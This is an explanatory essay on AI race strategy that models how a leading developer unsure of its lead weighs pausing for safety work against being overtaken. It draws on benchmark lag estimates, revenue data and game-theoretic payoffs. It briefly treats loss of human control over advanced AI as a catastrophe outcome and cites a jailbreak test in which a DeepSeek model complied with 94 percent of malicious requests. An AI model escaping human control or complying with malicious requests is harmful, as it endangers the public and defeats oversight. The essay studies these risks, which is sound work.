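# Precautionary racing: how an AI leader unsure of its lead weighs being overtaken against the dangers of speed

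## The choice facing a leader that does not know its margin

Precautionary racing is a strategy in the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A developer that follows it keeps working at full speed in case a rival is close behind, even though it thinks this is unlikely. The strategy is contentious because a developer in a hurry cuts short the safety checks on its systems. Many people inside and outside the AI companies fear that someone will eventually lose control of a very capable system this way, which would be a catastrophe for all the competitors and everyone else.

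A leader worried about the dangers of speed can pause, stopping or slowing its capability work and using the time for safety work. But its rival may keep going, and will overtake it if the pause lasts long enough. How long the leader can pause without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead, which it usually cannot observe.

### The leader and its margin

The leader is the company or state whose AI systems, released or not, are the most capable at a given time. Its margin, or lead, is the time the nearest rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. Suppose a company has a system in July that its closest competitor will match in November. Its margin in July is four months, whatever else it builds in the meantime. The company can pause for less than four months and still be ahead when it resumes, but if it pauses for longer and the competitor keeps working, the competitor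 overtakes it.

The risk of being overtaken during a pause depends heavily on whether the leader is a company or a country, because the nearest rival changes. OpenAI's nearest rivals are other American companies, chiefly Anthropic and Google, while the nearest rival of the United States is China. An American company that pauses alone risks being overtaken by other American companies. If every American company paused, the country would risk being overtaken only by Chinese developers, who are further back.

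Public argument mostly concerns the margin between countries. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued in his 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and that if they slow by more, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

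### Pausing too long and racing without need

Amodei's rule is easy to follow for a leader that knows its margin, but a leader that has to guess can go wrong in either direction. If it pauses when its margin is thin, a rival passes it, and the safety work it did during the pause may protect nobody if the rival did none. It can also race when its margin is wide, and so run a risk of catastrophe that it had time to reduce.

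These mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. A company that paused too long finds out when a competitor releases a stronger system, but one that raced without need may never find out, because its rival stays behind just as it would if the company's speed had made the difference.

In precautionary racing, a leader unsure of its margin continues at full speed because the margin might be thin, even if it probably is not. Its reason for hurrying differs from that of a company that knows a competitor is two weeks behind, or one that wants revenue and would hurry even without a rival. The precautionary racer would slow down if it were convinced that its margin was wide. Precaution in most fields means holding back when a danger is uncertain, but here the uncertain danger is losing first place, and the leader guards against it by maintaining its speed.

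Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), heard something close to this reasoning in Washington, where several people told her that the United States should first get further ahead and could then be more comfortable about slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the working answer is "the larger, the better". The evaluations she cites have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones over the past year. She thinks people still doubt the American lead because they worry about what the tests might miss, such as a hidden advantage that will soon speed China up. They also point to China's engineers and its electricity supply, which is about twice that of the United States. Qian replies that China is held back by a shortage of advanced chips and memory, so extra power would not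 give it more computing during a slowdown.

She argues that the problem is more psychological than technical. She seems right that the race has no stopping point, because a leader that cannot say what margin would satisfy it will keep racing at every margin. But the measurements show that the worry about what the tests miss has a basis.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to hold the top place between then and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

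Seven weeks probably underestimates a company's margin, because Epoch tracked models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, then OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company led for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counted any rise in the top score as a change of leader, however small, and notes that several of the leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

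The same data show how hard it can be to identify the leader, let alone measure its lead in weeks. In the scores Epoch published in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. The uncertainty range around each score was more than ten points wide, too wide to tell which company was ahead.

Gaps between countries are longer. Researchers often estimate them using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because Chinese companies publish most of their best models this way while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. In October 2025 it had found a gap of about three months.

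In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, meaning skill at breaking into computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap on its tests had narrowed from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a slightly longer lag for October 16, 2026, when the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so the difference does not prove that the gap grew between July and October.

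Direct estimates of China's lag range from about six to nine months. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that works on risks from AI, gives six and a half. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. He attributed this to American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

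### Why these figures do not settle the margin

A leader would be rash to plan its pause around a middle value from such numbers, for several reasons.

The lag depends heavily on the test. Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is a useful example because it was widely tested. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. On AISI's 70 narrow cyber tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In AISI's longer trials, where a model has to carry an attack through a whole simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scores just below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is seven months older. A leader that paused for five months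 would keep its lead by some of these measures and lose it by others.

The measured gap also depends on whether tests are public or private, because developers can train towards a public benchmark, deliberately or not. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It cautions that its data are imperfect. It also describes a bias in the other direction, because people who keep a benchmark private often run Chinese models through outside hosting firms, and poor hosting lowers a model's score. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, objects to CAISI's results because they depend heavily on a private benchmark and an unusual scoring method. It also finds Epoch's index incomplete. CAISI and Epoch both test coding with a bare command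 line and a fixed budget, whereas developers train their models to work inside much richer software.

The size of a lead can look very different depending on the unit used to measure it. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the top Chinese and American models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A leader considering a pause needs to know its lead in months, but a few percentage points may correspond to weeks of work or to most of a year, depending on how hard the last points are to gain.

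Even the figures in months measure something slightly different from the margin. A clear statement of the usual method comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. If a model comes out on date D with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached S, then

gap = D − T.

This measure gives the age of the frontier model that the follower has just matched. The margin is the time the follower will need to match what the leader has now. When GLM-5.2 matched the 3.4-month-old GPT-5.4 in June 2026, it scored 51, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The margin was the time an open model would need to reach 60, which nobody knew yet.

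The backward and forward figures agree if the follower stays a constant distance behind, but they differ when the frontier jumps. AISI saw such a jump in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest gains in cyber capability since its testing began. AISI therefore cautions that its figure of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will repeat those gains. In an early check that July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models.

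Epoch AI's index can also miss models that the public cannot test. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, selected partners were already using it to find software flaws, ahead of any public release. Epoch's published table from that summer lists an early version of the model without an index score, so the highest-scoring model may not have been the most capable in the field.

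The American lead over China is probably larger than it looks from public releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch's finding that Chinese models trail by about seven months on average, and points out that Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which is its writer's personal estimate. Between two American companies, the correction could go either way. Each can see the other's published models but not its unreleased ones, so a company that compares its own internal models with its rival's public ones will overestimate its margin by however much the rival is holding back.

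Finally, the margin may change in response to the pause. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, because they train on the outputs of American models, buy training data once it has become cheap, and copy proven methods. The article builds on work by IFP, an American think tank. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and past trends suggest that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimated that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, cuts that lead by around six and a half months. If so, a leader that holds back its new models also holds back material its followers learn from, and the gap might shrink by less than the length of the pause.

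That would make a pause safer than it looks. But there is little evidence on how much distillation contributes, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. The argument is also weaker for competition between American companies, which depend less on one another's outputs.

### A running example

In an example with invented numbers, a leader thinks its margin is 1, 4 or 9 months, with probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 percent. These margins are of the same order as measured ones. One month resembles a close race between American companies, and nine months is near the top of the estimates for China. The leader can carry on without a pause, pause for 3 months, or pause for 6 months.

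Without a pause, the leader's work carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. A pause of 3 months lowers that to 14 percent and a pause of 6 months to 10 percent, so the later months of safety work reduce the risk less than the earlier ones. A rival that overtakes the leader runs a 20 percent risk, the same as a leader that never paused.

The leader gives a value to each of three possible outcomes. Coming first without a catastrophe is worth 100, a rival coming first without a catastrophe is worth 40, and a catastrophe is worth 0, whoever causes it.

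The payoff of each option is then the value of first place multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens. A leader that stays in front with a risk r of catastrophe gets

(1 − r) × 100,

which is 80 without a pause, 86 after 3 months and 90 after 6. If the pause is longer than the margin, the rival takes over, and the rival's risk and the lower value of second place apply:

(1 − 0.20) × 40 = 32.

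A leader that does not pause stays ahead in every case. With a margin of 1 month, it loses its lead if it takes either pause. With 4 months, it can take the shorter pause and stay ahead, but not the longer one. With 9 months, it can take either and stay ahead.

| Leader's choice | Margin of 1 month (20%) | Margin of 4 months (40%) | Margin of 9 months (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80 | 80 | 80 |
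| Pause of 3 months | 32 | 86 | 86 |
| Pause of 6 months | 32 | 32 | 90 |

The table shows both kinds of mistake. A leader with a margin of 1 month that pauses for 3 months ends up with 32 when it could have had 80. A leader with a margin of 9 months that does not pause ends up with 80 when it could have had 90. The chance of being overtaken is 20 percent for the shorter pause and 60 percent for the longer one. A leader that refuses even the shorter pause is racing as a precaution, since it would probably keep first place if it paused. Whether that refusal is sensible depends on the rule the leader uses to weigh the rows against each other.

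The example assumes that the rival never pauses and that, once it has passed the leader, it stays in front. It also assumes that the margin does not grow while the leader waits, though it might if the rival depends on the leader's models. The leader knows exactly how much a month of work improves safety, which no real company does. The 40 for second place is probably the most questionable of the invented numbers, because every 32 in the table comes from it. A leader that would be just as happy to see the rival win safely would use 100 instead, and each 32 would become 80. If it thought the rival's victory was as bad as a catastrophe, each would become 0.

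## What a leader loses when a rival overtakes it

In the running example, the leader values its rival's safe victory at 40, on a scale where its own safe victory is worth 100. The 60-point difference is everything it expects to lose by coming second. A company would lose mostly revenue, investment and staff, while a state would lose military and political position. Both would also lose influence over how people build and use the technology. Some writers expect a far greater loss, because a winner with sufficiently advanced AI might take power that nobody could win back.

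Whether 40 is reasonable depends mostly on how long the loss would last. The evidence on that is much better for companies than for states.

### What a company loses

OpenAI fell behind Anthropic commercially in 2026, an example of what an overtaken company can lose. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, OpenAI's revenue reached $13 billion in 2025, nearly triple Anthropic's. For 2026, OpenAI expects $35 billion, while Goldman Sachs expects $53 billion for Anthropic. Part of the gap is due to accounting, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies as revenue and OpenAI excludes the cloud companies' share.

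Falling behind also made it harder to raise money. OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing to 2027 amid reports that Anthropic had passed it in revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. Anthropic listed in November, and investors soon valued it at $1.8 trillion, compared with about $1.27 trillion for OpenAI in private trading.

Yet a company in second place can still become very large in a fast-growing market, and OpenAI's business kept growing. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $13 billion in August 2025 and more than $40 billion a year later. Customers did not desert it either. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that among businesses using the expense-management firm Ramp, 34.4 percent were using Anthropic in April 2026 and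 32.3 percent were using OpenAI.

OpenAI's case is an imperfect guide to what a leader would lose by pausing, because OpenAI never paused. Anthropic passed it by focusing early on business customers and selling a popular coding tool, Claude Code. A leader that stopped its capability work could still sell its existing products, and would probably lose customers gradually as rivals released better products.

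There is less evidence about whether an overtaken lab loses staff. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic expects top scientists to keep moving to wherever the frontier is. If that also holds between companies, an overtaken lab would lose researchers just when it needed them to catch up. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that talent still flows between the leading labs, which should help an overtaken lab recruit.

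### How long a company stays behind

A commercial lead can last much longer than a lead in capability. The median model led Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, whereas OpenAI led the market for about three years after it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Since the autumn of 2025, though, the commercial lead has been less secure too. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI looked unbeatable until that autumn, Google then became the company to beat, and Anthropic had replaced it by spring 2026. By April, OpenAI was already closing the gap with GPT-5.5. In the third quarter, its revenue from business customers doubled from the previous quarter, helped by discounts.

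A company could still fail to recover from a few bad months if it ran out of money. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about eleven times its annualised revenue. Most of its customers' spending depends on how much they use its models, so its income can drop quickly while its bills stay the same. The company warned investors that slower growth than expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

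Lost customers may also be hard to win back. According to PitchBook's investment analysis *Anthropic* (2026), a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but the cost of switching suppliers does not shrink in the same way, because businesses build tools like Claude Code deep into their own systems. This cost would help a pausing leader keep its customers at first, but would make it harder to win them back once they had paid to move. The strength of this effect is unclear. Several business leaders told Axios that their IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch as the market changes.

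Past reversals would be a poor guide if AI began to do most of the work of improving AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the company's prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. The first company to do so might gain a permanent lead, depending on how fast AI then improved.

### What a state loses

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies must stay well ahead of China, and its paper describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so a capability that appears in America in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China uses AI better in its economy and army than America does, and Chinese data centres running cheap models spread through poorer countries.

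The most concrete loss is first access to cyber capabilities. With early access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had got there first, the Chinese government could have used the same ability to break into American infrastructure. This is persuasive, since a few months are enough to find many software flaws. The advantage is temporary, because leading open models trailed by only four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests, but an attacker could do lasting harm in that time.

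Anthropic also expects armies to deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. That seems likelier for software than for weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that AI advances will quickly lead to military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and better AI does not immediately produce the factories to make them.

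The political argument for staying ahead is partly that AI could remove a limit on repression, since authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people. Anthropic also thinks that the countries that build the best systems will shape the rules for using them. But in Anthropic's bad scenario, China gains influence from second place by selling cheap models that are good enough, so being first is evidently only part of what decides political influence.

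Anthropic's bad scenario also exposes a weakness in the running example, where a leader loses nothing until its pause outlasts its margin, and then loses first place all at once. In the scenario, America is still in front, and the harm comes from how narrow its lead is. A leader with a nine-month margin that paused for six months would resume three months ahead. In the example it would still get the full 90 points, but Anthropic would describe its position as neck and neck. On that view, a leader loses something by pausing even if it stays in first place.

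If America lost its AI lead to China, the loss might be temporary. Anthropic describes a continuing contest with no finish line, which it thinks computing power will largely decide. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and AI systems that help build their successors would speed this up. By that reasoning, an American lead would be durable, but a Chinese lead would be fragile. Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter export controls America would have about 11 times China's computing power. If America paused and fell behind but kept that advantage, it would have a good chance of regaining the lead, unless China used its time in front to make its own lead permanent.

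Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that much of the lobbying based on a race with China comes from the technology industry. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check each step.

### Whether the winner keeps its power

A leader's worst fear is that a rival will gain a lead large enough to end the contest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead that allows complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in a 2024 essay that AI far beyond human ability would give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage, and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. If he is right, second place might be worth almost nothing.

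A narrow lead is decisive only if some level of AI dominates the level just below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be more gradual. In their illustration, a country with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If so, a rival that passed the leader by a few months would have to extend its lead a long way to win anything permanent.

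They give several reasons why keeping a lead would be hard. Adding computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, making it easier to catch up than to move the frontier. A follower can also learn from the leader's outputs or steal its model. They place AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the most determined efforts of a powerful state. The measurements so far support them. Chinese labs have about a sixteenth of the computing power of the top American ones, yet they trail by well under a year.

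Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect that a state about to lose might sabotage or bomb the winner's data centres. This might prevent domination, but having to fight a war to escape it would still be a great loss. Rendall and colleagues treat war as a separate danger of the race. They think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

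They also argue that very rapid progress makes humans more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country dominates the others. The running example counts that outcome as a catastrophe, so its probability belongs in the rival's 20 percent risk. It is not a reason to raise the 40, which applies only if the rival wins without a catastrophe.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning an AI race would bring domination, which should make second place more attractive, but their payoffs do not reflect this. In their model, two competitors can each race or hold back. Their doubts lead them to lower the payoff from 4 to 3 for racing while the rival holds back, but they leave the payoff for falling behind at 0. Yet they also write that without decisive advantage, defeat loses "much of its anticipated horror", since other countries could catch up. They ask readers not to put much weight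 on the exact numbers, but a higher payoff for falling behind could change which choice is best. Each side gets 1 when both race, so if falling behind were worth more than 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

History offers some evidence that large advantages often fall short of control. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis points out that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful. It also held a nuclear lead over the Soviet Union in the 1950s and did not attack to keep it. These cases offer only a little comfort to a country that falls behind, because a winner other than the United States might show less restraint, and none of these advantages resembled the one Aschenbrenner expects.

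Analysts disagree about whether AI could ever make an enemy's nuclear weapons useless. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that very advanced AI might do so by finding the enemy's submarines or building an impenetrable missile shield. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even if the attacker had superintelligent AI. Nobody can test either claim with today's systems.

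A rival must also want to dominate. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and chips. That spending shows China wants to be strong in AI, but a government could spend as much for economic reasons alone. China's intentions might change once it was ahead, though, so a leader cannot take much reassurance from what China wants now.

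The evidence suggests that a country could probably recover from falling a few months behind. But that evidence comes from AI systems far weaker than the ones the argument is about, and it cannot rule out a permanent loss.

### A rival at home and a rival abroad

Anthropic's paper argues for keeping democracies in front, which gives one American company little reason to fear another. If OpenAI overtook Anthropic during a pause, the United States would still have first access to new cyber capabilities, and its armed forces could still buy the best models. Anthropic would lose revenue and standing, but the country would lose very little and might even prefer several strong labs. An investor in both companies told Axios that a single dominant lab would be the bigger concern, because government bodies will need to shop around.

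If the rival were Chinese, the leader might lose less business, but the United States might lose much more. Anthropic notes that businesses have been slow to adopt Chinese open-weight models, so a Chinese lab in first place might not take many of its customers. The United States, however, would no longer have first access to new capabilities.

An American AI company can overstate what it stands to lose if it counts the country's loss as its own. If it paused alone, the other American labs would still be ahead of the Chinese ones, so a lab that cites China as its reason for not pausing alone is usually counting a loss that its pause would not cause.

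The difference between losing to a domestic rival and losing to a foreign one would matter less if the winner's power were permanent. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligent AI could also empower dictators at home. In that case, a domestic rival could do lasting harm to the company it overtook and to everyone else.

### Fear of a reckless rival

A leader may also fear a rival because it thinks the rival is careless. If the rival loses control of its AI, the leader suffers along with everyone else, so the leader has to count that risk among the losses from being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues worry that developers who ignore safety may reach superintelligence first. They also describe the unilateralist's curse, in which any of several actors can take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious one decides for all.

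In the running example, a leader that is overtaken has an expected payoff of 32. If it thinks the rival's risk of catastrophe is 40 percent instead of 20, that payoff falls to 0.6 × 40 = 24. For a leader that does not care who wins, and so values a safe victory by the rival at 100, the payoff falls by more, from 80 to 60. A lab with no selfish wish to be first can therefore still have a strong reason to stay ahead.

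The 40 is the value of a safe victory by the rival, so the leader should count the rival's carelessness only in the rival's risk and not lower the 40 as well.

It is hard to know whether a rival is reckless. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites CAISI's finding that, under a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are good evidence that the model would help criminals, but much weaker evidence of whether its developer would lose control of a stronger system, which is the danger in the example. Rendall and colleagues expect even developers who try to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe, so a leader may mistake a difference of opinion for recklessness.

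A pausing leader can also make its rival safer. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away its safety methods. They cite the United States, which shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the example, if the leader's published work cut its rival's risk from 20 to 10 percent, the leader's payoff from being overtaken would rise from 32 to 36. This would work only if the rival adopted the methods, which might slow it down.

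### What would change the value of 40

The running example assumes that a rival that passes the leader stays in front. A leader can drop this assumption by treating the value of second place as an average of a temporary loss and a lasting one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a temporary loss leaves the leader with 80 points and a lasting loss with 10. If p is the chance that the loss lasts, then

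second-place value = 80 × (1 − p) + 10 × p.

This gives 40 when p is about 57 percent. The table shows how the result changes with p and with the rival's risk of catastrophe.

| Chance that the loss lasts | Second-place value | Payoff if the rival's risk is 20% | Payoff if the rival's risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 | 53 | 40 |
| 57% | 40 | 32 | 24 |
| 90% | 17 | 14 | 10 |

For an American company overtaken by another, 40 looks too low. The top model changes often, and even OpenAI's long commercial lead ended, so the chance of a lasting loss seems well below 57 percent. The value would fall if the company had large fixed bills and couldn't raise money, or if it expected AI to start automating AI research during its pause.

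A value of 40 is easier to defend if China overtakes the United States. The value would be higher if the United States kept its advantage in chips, which would help it recover, and lower if it loosened export controls or if evidence showed that a lead in AI quickly becomes military power. The value also depends heavily on how the leader judges the two possible winners. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to spread automated repression will choose a low number, while someone who also distrusts what the American government would do with a monopoly will see less difference between first and second place.

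The leader controls some of these conditions. For instance, a company that has signed smaller computing contracts can survive longer in second place, so it has less to fear from a pause.

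## How much of the shared danger a racing lab counts

When a business drops OpenAI for Anthropic, one company's loss is the other's gain. First place in the race works the same way, since some lab will win it whatever speed they all go. A catastrophe, however, would destroy every lab's business at once and harm people who had no part in the race. A lab that speeds up therefore gets the full increase in its own chance of first place but bears only part of the danger it adds.

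Economists call harm that one party imposes on others an externality, as when a factory pollutes a river that people downstream use. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that in an AI race the danger also falls on the racers. Even a selfish lab therefore has some reason to be careful, but less than it would have if it counted everyone's losses. The losses it leaves out are the hazard externality.

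### Rivals, the public and later generations

The size of the hazard externality depends on whose losses one counts. Harm to rival labs is the smallest part. If three equally valuable labs share the market and one causes a catastrophe that destroys all three businesses, that lab would have counted only the loss of its own.

Harm to the public is much larger than the lab's own loss. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for some 340 million Americans. At Anthropic's $1.8 trillion valuation, a 1 percent risk of losing the whole business amounts to an expected loss of $18 billion. A lab that considered only its own value would therefore ignore a harm to Americans almost 2,000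 times as large. This comparison assumes a catastrophe that kills everyone. If it killed one American in a hundred and still destroyed the company, the harm to the public would be about 19 times the company's loss.

Companies normally count some of the harm they do to others because liability law makes them pay for it, but courts cannot collect more than a company has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not fully compensate its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether AI developers would be judgment-proof if they owed about $20 billion, an amount that insurers could mostly cover. A catastrophe would cost far more, and no commercial insurer can cover human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

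The people who run AI labs may care about more than the company's value, since the worst catastrophes would kill them and their families too. It is hard to know how much this affects their decisions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that lose only their profits in a disaster. They note that firms that also counted society's losses would find it easier to hold back.

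Whether to count later generations is more controversial. Human extinction would prevent an enormous number of people from ever living, and some philosophers think this would be by far the greatest loss. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that many people reject this view, and that a government following it would demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that the threat to people now alive is enough to justify far more spending on prevention, and that a policy based on that threat alone would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much. If they are right, a government can account for most of the danger a racing lab ignores without taking a side on later generations.

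Counting only the living has another consequence, which favours speed. Advanced AI might cure diseases and slow ageing, and people who are old or ill now would miss this if it came late. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would extend this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as

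(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about a third.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows a delay for safety work, he finds that it is usually best not to delay if the initial risk is low, and to delay a few years if it is high. So a decider who counted everyone alive would not always want to go slower than the labs. The choice would depend on how dangerous the technology is and how much safer a delay would make it.

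### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how much faster labs go because they ignore some of the danger. He models three identical labs and counts only the harm they do to each other, so his hazard externality is the smallest of the versions above.

The model covers the takeoff, the period from when AI can automate the programming behind AI research to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research (making models stronger) and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates because better models speed up the research that produces their successors, so the labs need about 15 months to get halfway and about 3 months for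 the rest. Gan places three quarters of the danger in those last 3 months.

He expresses the danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. Adding up the monthly hazards gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. At full speed, H is 1.39 over the whole takeoff, and the probability is 75 percent.

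Some of this danger comes from using a powerful model and builds up with every month of use. The rest comes from training stronger models that nobody understands yet and builds up with every gain in capability. Safety research reduces both by adding to a stock of knowledge. A year of research at the usual 5 percent cuts the hazard of every later model to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

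A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level, exposed to the models it already has. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. At full speed, the extra knowledge from a month's delay removes 10.8 percent and the extra exposure adds 2.6 percent, so V is about 8.3 percent when calculated from unrounded figures. That month would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to just under 73 percent.

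V falls as the labs slow down, because the earlier slowing has already removed much of the hazard. Each decision-maker keeps slowing until the benefit of another month of delay no longer outweighs the loss. That loss is far larger for a racing lab than for the industry as a whole.

### The hurdle a month must clear

Suppose a common rule sets one speed for all three labs to maximise their combined value. A month's delay then changes nothing about who wins, because all the labs slow down together. The only cost is that their profits arrive a month later. Gan discounts future profits by 3 percent a year, or 0.25 percent a month, and calls this rate r. The common rule keeps slowing the labs as long as

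V ≥ r.

A lab that chooses its own speed has more to lose from a month's delay. When the three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize. In the model, a month's head start improves a lab's odds against each rival by almost 8 percent, which raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth three times what a lab keeps whether or not it wins, so if a lab keeps 1 unit, its expected total is 1 plus a third of 3, or 2 units. The head start adds 0.05 units, or 2.5 percent. With the 0.25 percent for later profits included, a month's delay lowers the lab's expected total by 2.75 percent.

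The lab also gains less from the delay. When only one of the three labs waits a month, the industry's cumulative hazard falls by a third of V. All three benefit equally from the lower risk, but the lab that waited counts only its own benefit. For waiting to be worthwhile, V must therefore be three times what the lab loses by waiting, or 8.25 percent.

For N labs, the condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

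Here π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, which Gan sets at one half. κ (kappa) is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a head start raises the chance of winning. At his value of 0.075, a lab with a one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time. He splits the hurdle into three parts.

| Part of the racing lab's hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
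|---|---|---|
| Discounting of later profits | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.50 |
| Total | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.25 |

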